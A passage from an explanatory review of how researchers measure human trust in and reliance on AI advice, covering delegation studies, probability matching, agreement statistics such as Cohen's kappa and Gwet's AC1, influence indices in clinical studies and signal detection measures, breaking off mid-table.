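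People also value saving effort, even when it doesn't save time. In the experiment by Dizon and colleagues, students told to rely on the assistant averaged 5.7 clicks, compared with 10.0 for students without one, but they didn't finish measurably faster. *Choose Your Agent* (2026), a study of AI help in negotiations, concludes from earlier research that adoption should not be treated as a proxy for effectiveness, because users weigh mental effort against performance.

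Higher stakes often make people keep control, but the evidence is mixed. The trivia teams had good reason to be careful about letting an AI buzz in, because a wrong answer could lose the team points and shut it out of the question. Muted AIs still offered suggestions on later questions that the team discussed together, so a team could refuse to let an AI answer alone and still value its knowledge. However, Dizon and colleagues found no measurable link between the type of operation and use of the assistant, and students sent it slightly more messages for deletions than for updates. They caution that message counts are a coarse measure, since people may respond to risk by using an assistant more carefully rather than less often.

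Some people keep work because they want it to be their own. In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) asked 289 American adults about 45 possible uses of AI agents, with each person judging nine. Respondents were more willing to automate a task when they trusted the agent more, expected to save money or had already used AI for that task, and less willing when they thought automation would make the activity less fulfilling. Concern about privacy was not associated with their preferences after controlling for the other factors.

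The survey measured what people say they want, which can differ from what they do. Ma and colleagues asked their 20 professionals how involved they usually stay when working with an agent, then rated their involvement during the task on the same five-point scale. Seven of the 12 participants with less data-science expertise overstated their involvement, and none understated it. Part of the gap may be because the question was about their usual work and the task was unfamiliar.

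### How often people trust an AI and still keep control

*Following Delegation Traces to Study Human Oversight in Interaction with Multimodal AI* (Chiatti, Matteucci and Schiaffonati, 2026) measured both trust and delegation. The 56 participants, mostly computer science students in Milan, watched seven short videos and answered a question about the order of events in each. They then saw an answer presented as an AI's, rated their trust in the system from 0 to 4, and chose what they would do with a similar task in future: reject the AI's help, use it but check the output, or delegate fully.

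Participants chose full delegation in 12.2 percent of the 392 trials, checking in 58.7 percent and rejection in 29.1 percent. A researcher who counted only full delegation would report a rate of 12 percent, while one who counted any use of the AI would report 71 percent.

Trust strongly influenced these choices. When a participant's trust was one point above their own average, their odds of choosing a higher level of delegation were about 15 times as high. Even so, in 172 (79.3 percent) of the 217 trials with a trust rating of 3 or 4, participants chose to check the output or reject the AI's help. At the highest rating, they chose full delegation in 27 of 64 trials.

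In this study, full delegation was good evidence of trust, because only three of the 48 trials with it had a trust rating of 2 or lower. But keeping some control was weak evidence of distrust, because half of the 344 trials in which participants did so had a high trust rating. A low delegation rate could therefore come from people who distrust an AI or from people who trust it and want to check anyway.

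Participants only said what they intended to do and did not actually delegate anything. Checking also took them no time or effort, so the study may overstate how often they would check under time pressure. Chiatti and colleagues point out that someone who is short of time, tired or lacking expertise may delegate to a system they trust less.

Delegation also rose during the session. With trust held constant, the odds of choosing a higher level of delegation increased by about 22 percent with each video, although the estimate is imprecise (95 percent confidence interval: 2 to 45 percent). Trust showed no such trend. Participants may have been learning the task, getting used to the AI or getting tired, and the design can't separate these explanations.

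## Is trust calibrated when the rate matches the AI's accuracy?

People can follow an AI exactly as often as it is right and still make poor decisions. The framework of Schoeffer and colleagues shows this, although they call the matching rate the "optimal level of adherence". Under their definitions, if an AI is right 70 percent of the time, following it less often than that is under-reliance, which implies too little trust, and following it more often is over-reliance, which implies too much.

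### One rate, four results

In one example, an AI answers ten two-option questions and gets seven right. A person gives the AI's answer on seven questions and the other answer on three. Because there are only two options, overriding a wrong answer always produces the right one.

| Right answers followed | Wrong answers followed | Right answers overridden | Wrong answers overridden | Final accuracy |
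|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 100% |
| 6 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 80% |
| 5 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 60% |
| 4 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 40% |

The person follows seven answers in every row, so each additional wrong answer they follow means they also override one more right answer, and their accuracy falls by two questions.

For the general case, let *a* be the AI's accuracy and *r* the share of its answers that the person follows. Schoeffer and colleagues' result for two options can be written as

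|*a* + *r* − 1| ≤ final accuracy ≤ 1 − |*a* − *r*|,

where the vertical bars mean the size of a number regardless of its sign. With a 70 percent accurate AI, someone who follows 20 percent of its answers will be right on 10 to 50 percent of questions, and someone who follows 90 percent will be right on 60 to 80 percent.

A perfect score requires matching, because the upper limit reaches 100 percent only when *r* equals *a*. But the matching rate is among the least informative about how good the decisions were. For this AI, the range of possible scores is 60 points wide at every rate from 30 to 70 percent, and it then narrows until someone who follows every answer is right on exactly 70 percent.

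The agreement rate can also match the AI's accuracy when the person ignores the AI. Someone who always knows the right answer will agree with a 70 percent accurate AI on 70 percent of questions without looking at its answers, and all of that is baseline agreement.

### What matching costs

Now suppose the person can't tell the AI's right answers from its wrong ones, and follows a random 70 percent of them. They are right when they follow a right answer or override a wrong one:

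0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58.

If people had always followed the AI, they would have been right 70 percent of the time. With a 90 percent accurate AI, matching its accuracy by following it in a random 90 percent of cases gives 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82 percent correct, compared with 90 percent for always following it. If *a* is the AI's accuracy, the loss from matching is (1 − *a*)(2*a* − 1), which is largest, at 12.5 percentage points, when the AI is right 75 percent of the time.

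These are long-run averages, and luck matters in small samples. Schoeffer and colleagues calculate that someone who follows seven of ten answers at random has an 18 percent chance of beating the AI, which is 70 percent accurate.

Someone who follows an AI at a rate matching its accuracy does better than someone who always follows it only if they override more than half of its wrong answers. With a 70 percent accurate AI, for example, they override 30 answers in every 100. They gain a point for each wrong answer they override and lose a point for each right one, so they come out ahead only if more than 15 of those 30 answers are wrong, which is more than half of the AI's 30 errors. The same threshold applies at any accuracy above 50 percent, because a person who matches always overrides as many answers as the AI gets wrong.

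People often follow an AI at a rate below its accuracy. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, participants decided whether used cars were overpriced, with help from an AI that judged 75 percent of the listings correctly. One group saw only the AI's overall verdict and followed it 64.9 percent of the time. Another group also saw the AI's separate verdicts on the photographs and the specifications, with an explanation for each, and followed the AI 74.1 percent of the time. If trust is calibrated when the rate matches the AI's accuracy, the fuller display calibrated it almost perfectly.

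But the second group caught only 35.4 percent of the AI's errors, compared with 43.8 percent in the first group, and the differences in error-catching across the study's four displays could be due to chance. The second group's final accuracy was 66.9 percent, about 8 points lower than if they had accepted every verdict. The first group scored 61.8 percent, but following a 75 percent accurate AI more often would explain nearly all of the second group's gain.

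Patton, Wickens and colleagues (2023), in *Supporting detection of hostile intentions*, found an even closer match. Their participants tried to identify which of six ships on a screen was hostile and whether it was hunting or shadowing them. An automated aid highlighted the likeliest ship and was right 87 percent of the time. Participants chose the highlighted ship in 87 percent of trials, which Patton and colleagues call "the more calibrated level" of reliance. But participants also chose it in 71 percent of the trials in which the aid was wrong.

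Participants named both the ship and its behaviour correctly in 75 percent of trials. When they chose the right ship, they got its behaviour right 93 percent of the time, so they must have chosen the right ship in about 81 percent of trials, which is still below the aid's 87 percent.

### Probability matching

Psychologists have studied a similar habit, called probability matching, in much simpler choices. In *Probability matching is not the default decision making strategy*, Saldana, Claidière and colleagues (2022) asked people to choose repeatedly between two shapes, one of which paid a reward on 70 percent of trials and the other on the remaining 30 percent. Always choosing the better shape wins 70 percent of the time, while choosing it on 70 percent of trials wins only 58 percent (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3).

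After 420 trials, only 13 of 39 participants were choosing the better shape almost every time, while 11 were matching. Most of the others fell in between or chose at random. With three shapes, 26 of 39 settled on the best one. Money alone doesn't remove the habit. *To maximize or randomize?* (Lo, Marlowe and Zhang, 2021) found strong evidence of matching in a guessing game with real payoffs.

Saldana and colleagues think people match because they are looking for a pattern in the rewards, and that they give up the search sooner when it gets harder. They cite earlier findings that people who match when there is no pattern do better than others when there is one. Someone who varies how they respond to an AI may likewise be trying to learn when it fails. That could help if the AI's errors have a pattern, but it lowers accuracy if they don't.

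Choosing between shapes is only an analogy, because it involves no advice to evaluate. Patton and colleagues' participants followed the aid less often when it was wrong, so they were not simply matching.

Considering advice also takes time. Lehner, Mullin and Cohen (2013), in *When Should a Decision Maker Ignore the Advice of a Decision Aid?*, imagine a person who is right 60 percent of the time alone and has an aid that is right 70 percent of the time. The person accepts half of its advice at random. After rejecting advice, they have less time to solve the problem and are right only 40 percent of the time. Their overall accuracy is then 55 percent, worse than without the aid.

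If the person instead accepts 70 percent of the good advice and 30 percent of the bad, accuracy rises to 66 percent, which is better than working alone but still worse than always accepting. Lehner and colleagues conclude that people who can't tell good advice from bad should either always accept it or always ignore it.

### Why the best rate depends on the person

The best rate of reliance depends on the person's accuracy as well as the AI's, because the alternative to relying on the AI is relying on the person. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) proposes judging reliance by whether the AI was expected to do better than the person, not by whether it turned out to be right. By that standard, the best rate for an imperfect AI can be 100 percent, as in the earlier case of automation that is right 99 percent of the time.

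When accuracy varies between items, the best rate can be anywhere from 0 to 100 percent. Suppose an AI is right on 90 percent of routine items and 50 percent of unusual ones. There are equal numbers of each, so its overall accuracy is 70 percent. A person can tell which kind an item is and decides whether to delegate it before seeing the AI's answer.

| Person's accuracy on both kinds | What to delegate | Best delegation rate | Accuracy at that rate | Highest possible accuracy when delegating 70% |
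|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | everything | 100% | 70% | 67% |
| 70% | routine items | 50% | 80% | 76% |
| 95% | nothing | 0% | 95% | 83.5% |

All three people use the same AI, and none of them should delegate 70 percent of the items. The last column assumes that they choose the best items to delegate, so delegating 70 percent at random would usually give worse results. Guo and colleagues base their benchmark on the same comparison, choosing either the person or the AI for each item, depending on which has the higher expected payoff.

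### Does it help if reliance rises with accuracy?

A weaker claim is that people's trust is calibrated if they rely more on more accurate AIs, even if the rate at which they rely on an AI doesn't match its accuracy. Benk and Sokol (2026) write in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* that researchers typically test for appropriate trust this way, by varying how trustworthy a system is and measuring how much people rely on it.

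The claim has some merit, because calibrated trust partly concerns the system as a whole. *CRiDiT* (2026), a testbed for measuring trust during use, checks whether a person's trust score is close enough to the system's trustworthiness score, a check that doesn't require the person to spot individual errors.

System-level calibration is also useful. Someone who is right 75 percent of the time and can't spot any of an AI's errors should still ignore a 60 percent accurate AI and always follow a 90 percent accurate one.

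But this example also shows why a rise in reliance isn't enough. The person should switch from delegating nothing to delegating everything once the AI becomes more accurate than they are. If they instead delegated a random 60 percent of items to the weaker AI and 90 percent to the stronger one, their reliance would rise with the AI's accuracy. But with the weaker AI they would be right 66 percent of the time, compared with 75 percent alone.

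Sometimes the best response is to avoid the AI's answer. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2024), a lie-detection study, some participants learned before their final guess that the AI was right 20, 40 or 60 percent of the time. A random guesser would be right a third of the time, which implies three candidates. If the AI is right 20 percent of the time, its pick is the worst choice for someone who can't tell the candidates apart, because each of the other two is right 40 percent of the time on average. Matching the delegation rate to the AI's accuracy would mean choosing its pick a fifth of the time, which lowers expected accuracy from 40 to 36 percent.

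### Which comparisons support the weaker claim

The best comparison keeps the items and the AI's answers the same and changes only the accuracy researchers state to participants. Baseline agreement and the share of disagreements in which the AI is right are then the same in every group, apart from chance differences between participants. If people who see a higher figure agree or switch more often, the figure is the likely reason. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025), summarising an earlier experiment, reports that stated accuracy and observed accuracy both affected trust substantially, while the confidence score on each prediction had little effect.

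Even this design shows only that people respond sensibly to what researchers tell them. The same answers can't be both 60 and 90 percent accurate, so at least one group sees a figure that is wrong for those answers. To test whether people learn from experience, researchers could show groups different track records and then give everyone the same new items with the same AI answers.

Comparing AIs that give different answers provides much weaker evidence of calibrated trust when the measure is an agreement or switch rate. As the earlier examples showed, both rates can rise with the AI's accuracy even if the person's view of the AI stays the same.

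Delegation rates are less vulnerable if people decide before seeing the AI's answer, because answers they haven't seen can't explain why two groups delegate different shares of the same items. This comparison requires both groups to get the same items. Biswas and colleagues gave their AI a different accuracy on each of three tasks, so a simple comparison of delegation rates across those tasks would mix the effect of accuracy with the effect of the task.

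All of these tests also require someone to know how accurate the AI is at what the user needs. Benk and Sokol describe a hiker who asks an AI which path to take as a storm approaches. The AI correctly recommends the shorter path, but that path has no trees for shelter, and the hiker slips on the wet ground and is hurt. The AI was right about which path was shorter, but that doesn't settle whether the hiker should have followed its advice.

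A system-level test can't show whether people rely on the AI for the right items, so researchers need to look within a single system as well. Zhang and colleagues compared how often participants switched to the AI's answer at different levels of AI confidence. When participants couldn't see the confidence scores, they switched about equally often at every level. When they could, they switched more often if confidence was above 80 percent, and seemed to switch less often if it was below 60 percent.

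## What does correcting agreement for chance fix, and what does it leave?

Baseline agreement is also a problem for researchers who label data, since two annotators will agree on some items whatever they know. The usual remedy is a chance-corrected score. The best known is Cohen's kappa, written κ:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

Kappa is 1 when two judges always agree, 0 when they agree as often as expected by chance, and negative when they agree less often. If they agree on 80 percent of items and chance would give 60 percent, kappa is 0.5.

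Correcting for chance depends on a value for expected agreement. *Multi-Label Agreement* (2026) points out that nobody observes this value independently of the data. It comes from a model of how the judges would answer by chance, and different models can give very different scores for the same answers.

### Two models of chance

In Cohen's model of chance agreement, judges ignore the items but use each label as often as they actually did. *Yor-Sarc* (2026), a dataset of texts labeled as sarcastic or not, shows the calculation. To get the expected agreement, one multiplies the two annotators' rates of using each label, then adds the products. For the earlier pair of judges who each say "no" at random 90 percent of the time, expected and observed agreement are both 82 percent, so kappa is zero.

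Correcting for chance does not remove the effect of accuracy. The person in the earlier example is right 75 percent of the time and never sees the AI's answers. Suppose the correct answer is "yes" for half the items and neither the person nor the AI favours one answer, so chance agreement under Cohen's model is 50 percent. The person agrees with the 60 percent accurate AI on 55 percent of items and with the 90 percent accurate AI on 70 percent. Kappa rises from 0.10 to 0.40, although neither AI influenced the person.

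Geirhos and colleagues use the same formula but take expected agreement from the two accuracies. They mark every answer as right or wrong, and count how often both parties are right or both are wrong. The expected value is then the earlier formula for baseline agreement with two options. They call the result error consistency. For independent judges it is zero at both levels of AI accuracy:

- Weaker AI: (0.55 − 0.55) / (1 − 0.55) = 0
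- Stronger AI: (0.70 − 0.70) / (1 − 0.70) = 0

When a task has more than two options, error consistency counts two different wrong answers as a match, so it measures whether the person and the AI fail on the same items rather than whether they give the same answer.

In real data, a model can have high accuracy without high error consistency. Athreya and Malladi calculated both for 45 vision models that had to recognise objects from silhouettes. Thirty-four models were more accurate than the human observers, but only four of those matched the error consistency that people had with one another.

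Scores near zero need careful interpretation, because two independent judges will rarely score exactly zero in a finite sample. Geirhos and colleagues simulate independent judges to estimate how far chance alone can move the score. They use simulation partly because the confidence interval in Cohen's original paper turned out to be wrong, though many publications still use it.

The highest possible error consistency also depends on the two accuracies. If the person is right on 75 percent of items and the AI on 90 percent, they can be both right or both wrong on at most 85 percent of items, so error consistency can't exceed 0.5. With the weaker AI, the limit is 0.67.

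### Why a positive score doesn't show influence

In the earlier example with half easy and half hard items, the person and the AI agreed on 70.5 percent of items, compared with the 62.5 percent expected from their average accuracies. Error consistency is therefore

(0.705 − 0.625) / (1 − 0.625) = 0.21,

even though the person never saw an answer from the AI. If each instead did well where the other did badly, the score would be −0.21.

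In this example, correcting for chance makes the measure less sensitive to the mix of items. When easy items increase from 50 to 80 percent of the set, raw agreement rises by 12 points, but error consistency rises only from 0.21 to 0.23.

Shared difficulty can also produce high scores in practice. In Athreya and Malladi's silhouette test, Claude Opus 4.6 was about as consistent with people as people were with one another. The test involved no advice, so a researcher who found the same score between users and an AI adviser could be wrong to attribute it to the advice.

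A high error consistency score can also come from bad reliance. Someone who copies every answer of a 90 percent accurate AI is also 90 percent accurate, so expected agreement is 82 percent. Observed agreement is 100 percent, which gives an error consistency of 1. Someone who accepts all the AI's right answers and corrects all its wrong ones agrees with it on 90 percent of items. Because this person is always right, expected agreement is also 90 percent, and the score is 0. Anyone who used error consistency to measure calibrated trust would rank these two people in the wrong order.

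Between these extremes, the score still moves with the AI's accuracy. Suppose the person who is right 75 percent of the time switches to the AI's answer in 30 percent of disagreements, whether or not the AI is right. Calculated from the final answers, error consistency is 0.31 with the weaker AI and 0.20 with the stronger one. The switch rate is the same in both cases, but a researcher comparing the scores might conclude that the person relied less on the stronger AI. Part of the reason for the difference is that the advice changes the person's accuracy, which changes the agreement expected by chance.

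### When one label dominates

Cohen's kappa has another problem when nearly all the answers are the same. In each of the two tables below, the judges agree on 86 of 100 items.

| | Both say "no" | Only the first says "no" | Only the second says "no" | Both say "yes" | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly "no" | 85 | 7 | 7 | 1 | 86% | 0.05 |
| Evenly split | 43 | 7 | 7 | 43 | 86% | 0.72 |

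In the first row, each judge says "no" 92 percent of the time, so the agreement expected by chance is 85.3 percent, and the judges can exceed it by at most 14.7 percentage points. In the second row, expected agreement is 50 percent.

Kappa also becomes unstable. *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), which extracts reasoning from court judgments, notes that small changes in observed or expected agreement can then change kappa greatly. If both judges had said "no" on the one item where they both said "yes", kappa in the first row would have been −0.08.

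If one judge gives every item the same label and the other does not, observed and expected agreement are equal, so kappa is zero. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), a study of social media posts about AI harms, reports a kappa of 0.000 for this reason. In *How Usable Are Geospatial Foundation Models?* (2026), two raters agreed on 13 of 14 models and still had a kappa of zero. The paper also reports zero for an attribute on which they agreed on all 14, although kappa is undefined in that case because the formula divides zero by zero.

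In a larger example, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, 2026) asked 45 scientists to judge individual criticisms from human and AI reviews of 82 papers in *Nature* and its sister journals. For 27 of the papers, a second scientist judged the same criticisms.

| Question about each criticism | Items | Agreement | Cohen's kappa | Gwet's AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
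| Is it correct? | 908 | 85.8% | 0.28 | 0.82 |
| Does it have enough evidence? | 583 | 88.0% | 0.12 | 0.86 |
| How significant is it? (three levels) | 743 | 59.9% | 0.31 | 0.44 |

Across the three questions, kappa is lower where the scientists agreed more often. AC1, a score that the statistician Kilem Gwet proposed in 2001, is higher where they agreed more often. Kim and colleagues use AC1 as their main measure because the first two questions had very lopsided answers.

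AC1 has the same form as kappa but calculates expected agreement differently. With two labels, AC1's expected agreement is 2π(1 − π), where π is the average share of items to which the judges give one of the labels. When both judges give that label to the same share of items, this equals 100 percent minus kappa's expected agreement. As the share of items given one label approaches 100 percent, kappa's expected agreement rises towards 100 percent and AC1's falls towards zero. For the two rows of 100 items above, AC1 is 0.84 and 0.72.

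Some evidence favours AC1. *Multi-Label Agreement* cites simulations in which AC1 often varied less from sample to sample than several versions of kappa when more than two raters made yes-or-no judgements. It also reports Vach and Gerke's objection that AC1 uses a different model of chance from kappa's and so answers a different question. *Counting on Consensus* (2026), a guide to agreement measures, notes that some recent studies with very uneven labels report both AC1 and kappa.

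The objection matters for research on trust. The two judges who say "no" at random never look at an item, yet their AC1 is 0.78 because they share a habit. Counting a shared habit towards agreement may be reasonable if annotators choose the common label for good reasons, but it does little to show whether one judge has influenced the other.

The low kappa for evidence is informative too. The two scientists disagreed on about 70 of the 583 criticisms, so they gave the same answer about 88% of the time. But if they found the evidence insufficient equally often, the published figures imply that they agreed on an insufficient case only about 8 times. They rarely agreed on which criticisms lacked evidence. In fraud checks or code review, the rare label is usually the one that matters.

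A third score, prevalence-adjusted bias-adjusted kappa (PABAK), does not use label shares. For two labels, it is twice the agreement rate minus 1. *RupeeBias* (2026), a test of financial advice from language models, uses PABAK to check translations that its annotators nearly always accepted. Because PABAK only rescales raw agreement, accuracy and item mix still affect it as they affect raw agreement.

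### Measuring the baseline instead of calculating it

A stronger correction measures baseline agreement directly. Researchers give the same items to two comparable groups, only one of which sees the AI's answers, and calculate

(agreement with advice − baseline agreement) / (1 − baseline agreement).

The baseline is how often the group without advice gives the same answer as the AI. In the earlier two-option example, agreement with the stronger AI was 70 percent without advice and 79 percent with it, so the corrected rate is 0.09 / 0.30, or 30 percent. With the weaker AI, it is 0.135 / 0.45, also 30 percent. The correction recovers the switch rate in both cases without requiring anyone to answer the same item twice.

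The next table applies each measure to people who never see an AI's answers, so a measure of influence should give zero in every row. In the first three rows, half the items are "yes" and neither the people nor the AI favours one answer. In the last row, one item in ten is "yes".

| Example | Agreement | Cohen's kappa | AC1 | Error consistency | No-advice correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person right on 75%, AI on 60% | 55% | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 | 0 |
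| Person right on 75%, AI on 90% | 70% | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0 | 0 |
| Half easy, half hard items | 70.5% | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.21 | 0 |
| Both say "no" at random 90% of the time | 82% | 0 | 0.78 | 0.39 | 0 |

A measured baseline works in every row because it already includes the agreement that comes from shared difficulty and shared habits. Suppose people in the third row see the AI's answers and switch in 30 percent of disagreements. Their agreement rises to 79.4 percent, and correcting with the measured baseline gives 30 percent. Correcting with the calculated baseline of 62.5 percent would give 45 percent.

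The correction assumes that the groups are alike, which in practice means assigning people at random, and that they judge the same items. It also assumes that people with advice work as carefully on their own judgement as people without it. If they put in less effort because they expect help, the measured baseline no longer applies to them.

The correction also assumes that advice affects agreement only by leading people to adopt the AI's answer. Suppose an AI highlights part of an image, and this raises the accuracy of a person who ignores its verdict from 75 to 85 percent. If the AI is 90 percent accurate, agreement would rise from 70 to 78 percent. The correction would give a switch rate of 27 percent, even though the AI improved the person's own judgment and they never deferred to it.

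The correction also assumes that nobody abandons an answer that the AI shares. If people do, the correction gives only the net effect, and even a few abandoned answers lower the estimated switch rate a lot when the baseline is high. At a baseline of 70 percent, a person who switches in 30 percent of disagreements but also abandons 3 percent of shared answers would appear to switch in only 23 percent of disagreements.

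A high baseline also makes the estimate less precise. With 1,000 independent judgements in each group, the 30 percent estimate has a margin of error of about 11 points. Real studies usually collect many judgements from each person, which makes the margin wider. The estimate also applies only to the group, because nobody knows how a particular person would have answered the same items without advice.

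Even a perfect estimate, like any switch rate, can change with the AI's accuracy and doesn't show whether people switched on the right items.

### Influence in four medical studies

In *Under what influence*, Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues (2026) use each person's own first answer as the baseline, so they need no second group. They argue that several popular measures of reliance actually measure agreement because they ignore that first answer. Fregosi, Campagner and colleagues (2024) reached a similar conclusion in *Assessing appropriate reliance*, a review of metrics.

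Their influence index is the AI's chance-corrected agreement with the final answer minus its chance-corrected agreement with the first answer. They suggest correcting for chance with a relative of kappa, such as Krippendorff's alpha. The index is positive if people moved towards the AI, whether or not the AI was right.

They applied it to four studies in which clinicians made a diagnosis, saw an AI's advice and then gave a final diagnosis. The last column compares the odds of a correct diagnosis after the advice with the odds before it.

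| Study | Clinicians | Final agreement | Answers changed to the AI's | Influence index | Odds ratio for a correct diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Endoscopy videos | 274 | 81% | 7% | 0.13 | 1.21 |
| Heart traces (ECG) | 21 | 79% | 10% | 0.18 | 1.61 |
| Spinal X-rays | 7 | 72% | 19% | 0.27 | 2.00 |
| Knee MRI scans | 12 | 71% | 3% | 0.00 | 1.06 |

Where agreement was highest, at 81 percent, most of the answers that matched the AI's had already matched before the clinicians saw its advice. The clinicians changed about 8 percent of their answers, 7 percent towards the AI and 1 percent away from it, so agreement must have been about 75 percent beforehand. The X-ray and MRI studies ended with almost the same agreement, but the advice doubled the odds of a correct diagnosis in one and barely affected them in the other. The X-ray result comes from only seven orthopaedists who each judged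 12 images, so its size is very uncertain.

Agreement rates can also understate differences within a study. When clinicians reading heart traces saw AI advice without an explanation, novices finished with 82 percent agreement and experts with 72 percent. But novices had changed 25 percent of their answers to match the AI's, and experts only 6 percent. The gap in final agreement was smaller because novices had agreed with the AI less often than experts before seeing its advice.

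The X-ray study also shows that people sometimes abandon answers that the AI shares. The orthopaedists changed 24 percent of their answers, and 19 percent of all answers changed to match the AI's. Because the diagnosis was yes-or-no, the other 5 percent must have changed from matching the AI's answer to contradicting it. A comparison with a no-advice group would have shown only the net movement toward the AI's answers.

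The influence index measures how much the advice changed people's answers, so it can fall after an upgrade even if people are just as willing to follow the AI. When the two labels are about equally common, the index is roughly twice the net share of all answers that moved to the AI's. In the two-option example with a 30 percent switch rate, it would be 0.27 for the weaker AI and 0.18 for the stronger one, because people start out disagreeing with the stronger AI less often.

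The overall MRI figure is also hard to reconcile with the rest of that study. The index is zero for the radiologists as a whole but between 0.03 and 0.18 in every subgroup that Campagner and colleagues report.

To judge whether influence was beneficial, Campagner and colleagues sort cases by whether the first answer, the AI's answer and the final answer were right. Reliance counts as appropriate in these cases:

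- The person was wrong, the AI was right, and the person switched.
- The person was right, the AI was wrong, and the person stayed with their answer.
- Both were wrong, and the person changed to the right answer.
- Both were right, and the person kept the answer and became more confident.
- Both were wrong, and the person kept the answer but became less confident.

The appropriate reliance level is the share of all cases that meet one of these descriptions. A second score, appropriate influence, corrects that share for chance with the same formula as kappa. The formula's expected value assumes that the person's and the AI's decisions are independent and that the person's confidence is equally likely to rise or fall.

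In the endoscopy study, the appropriate reliance level was 51 percent and appropriate influence was −0.05, which implies that chance alone would have given a reliance level of about 53 percent. Appropriate influence was 0.04 for heart traces, −0.22 for X-rays and −0.59 for MRI scans. Campagner and colleagues interpret the negative scores as a sign that reliance often failed to improve decisions beyond chance.

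That reading seems too strong, because the model of chance oddly assumes a clinician who becomes more or less confident in every case. A radiologist who ignored the AI would keep both answer and confidence, and would earn credit only when the radiologist was right and the AI wrong. With the accuracies in the MRI study (79 percent for the radiologists and 80 percent for the AI) and independent errors, that is about 16 percent of cases, while the published scores imply a chance level of about 55 percent. This radiologist would score around −0.9. A radiologist who was already completely confident in a right answer couldn't earn credit for the AI's agreement either. In the X-ray study, appropriate influence was negative even though diagnoses improved.

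The appropriate reliance level also seems to depend on how researchers calculate it. *Calibrating Reliance* (Cabitza, Campagner and Tontini, 2026) uses the same definition and studies but reports 17 percent instead of 52 percent for heart traces, and 26 to 35 percent instead of 51 percent for endoscopy, which it splits into three tasks. One possible reason is that the calculations treat unchanged or missing confidence ratings differently. Such ratings affect most of the cases in which the clinician and the AI agreed from the start.

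Two other measures from Campagner and colleagues are easier to interpret. Self-anchoring bias compares how often people rejected right advice and stayed wrong with how often they accepted it and became right. Automation bias compares how often people gave up a right answer for wrong advice with how often they kept it. Both are odds ratios, so a value above 1 means the error was more common than the correct response. In the MRI study, self-anchoring bias was 6.94 and automation bias was 0.02, so the radiologists usually kept their own answer whether the AI was right or wrong. In the X-ray study, the values were 0.20 and 0.19, so the orthopaedists mostly responded correctly in both situations.

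Campagner and colleagues suggest an information campaign to make the radiologists more aware of what the AI can do. But the AI was only about one percentage point more accurate than they were, so following it every time would have improved their accuracy very little. To do much better, they would have had to recognise which of its diagnoses were right.

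## How can one measure whether people tell good AI output from bad?

To measure discrimination, researchers need to know two things about every item: whether the AI was right, and whether the person relied on it. Counting the four combinations gives a two-by-two table. This is the table for the careful reviewer in the earlier example:

| | Good drafts | Faulty drafts |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 68 | 2 |
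| Rejected | 12 | 18 |

The correct-reliance rate *H* comes from the first column (68 / 80 = 0.85) and the wrong-reliance rate *F* from the second (2 / 20 = 0.10). The top row shows that 68 of the 70 approved drafts, or 97 percent, were good. Customers care about this percentage, but it depends on the AI as well as the reviewer. Someone who approves at random would score 80 percent with this AI, and 95 percent with an AI whose drafts are good 95 percent of the time.

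The simplest measure of discrimination is *H* − *F*. It is 0.75 for the careful reviewer, 0 for anyone who approves at random, and 1 for someone who approves every good draft and no faulty one.

### Separating discrimination from willingness

Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people spot a faint signal among noise, splits *H* and *F* into two other numbers. It assumes that each AI output gives the person an impression of how good it is. Good outputs make a better impression on average, but the two groups overlap. The person relies on an output when the impression passes some cut-off. If the impressions in both groups follow bell curves (normal distributions) of equal width, then

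*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

*c* = −[*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)] / 2.

The function *z* turns a share into a position on the standard bell curve, so that *z*(0.50) is 0, *z*(0.84) is about 1 and *z*(0.16) is about −1. The first number, d-prime, is the distance between the centres of the two curves in standard deviations. It measures discrimination and is zero for someone who can't tell good output from bad. The second number, the criterion, is the position of the cut-off relative to the midpoint between the curves. A positive criterion means the person leans towards rejecting output, and a negative one means they lean towards accepting it.

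Suppose two more reviewers check the same 100 drafts. A lenient one approves 72 good drafts and 12 faulty ones, and a strict one approves 32 good drafts and 2 faulty ones.

| Reviewer | *H* | *F* | Approval rate | *H* − *F* | *d′* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 0.85 | 0.10 | 70% | 0.75 | 2.32 | 0.12 |
| Random | 0.70 | 0.70 | 70% | 0 | 0 | −0.52 |
| Lenient | 0.90 | 0.60 | 84% | 0.30 | 1.03 | −0.77 |
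| Strict | 0.40 | 0.10 | 34% | 0.30 | 1.03 | 0.77 |

The careful and random reviewers approve drafts at the same rate but have very different d-primes. The lenient reviewer approves more than twice as many drafts as the strict one, yet the two have the same d-prime. They judge drafts equally well and differ only in how good a draft has to look before they approve it.

*H* − *F* doesn't separate skill from leniency as cleanly as d-prime does. Someone with the same d-prime as these two but a criterion of zero would approve about 70 percent of the good drafts and 30 percent of the faulty ones, a gap of about 0.4 instead of 0.3. So the gap can widen just because a lenient person becomes somewhat stricter. But *H* − *F* doesn't assume bell curves, and it still works when a rate is exactly 0 or 1, where *z* is infinite and analysts have to adjust the data before they can calculate d-prime.

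No single criterion is best for everyone. If wrongly accepting and wrongly rejecting cost the same, the best criterion is

*c* = ln[(1 − *q*) / *q*] / *d′*,

where *q* is again the share of items on which relying is right. With 80 percent good drafts, a reviewer whose d-prime is 1.03 should set it at about −1.35 and approve nearly everything. But if sending a faulty reply does four times as much harm as holding back a good one, the best criterion for the same reviewer is zero.

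### Using graded ratings

If people rate their confidence in each output, researchers can see what would have happened at several cut-offs. Here a reviewer rates the 100 drafts from 1 (unfit to send) to 4 (surely fit). The last three columns show the result of approving every draft with that rating or higher.

| Rating | Good drafts | Faulty drafts | *H* | *F* | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
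| 4 | 40 | 2 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 42% |
| 3 | 24 | 4 | 0.80 | 0.30 | 70% |
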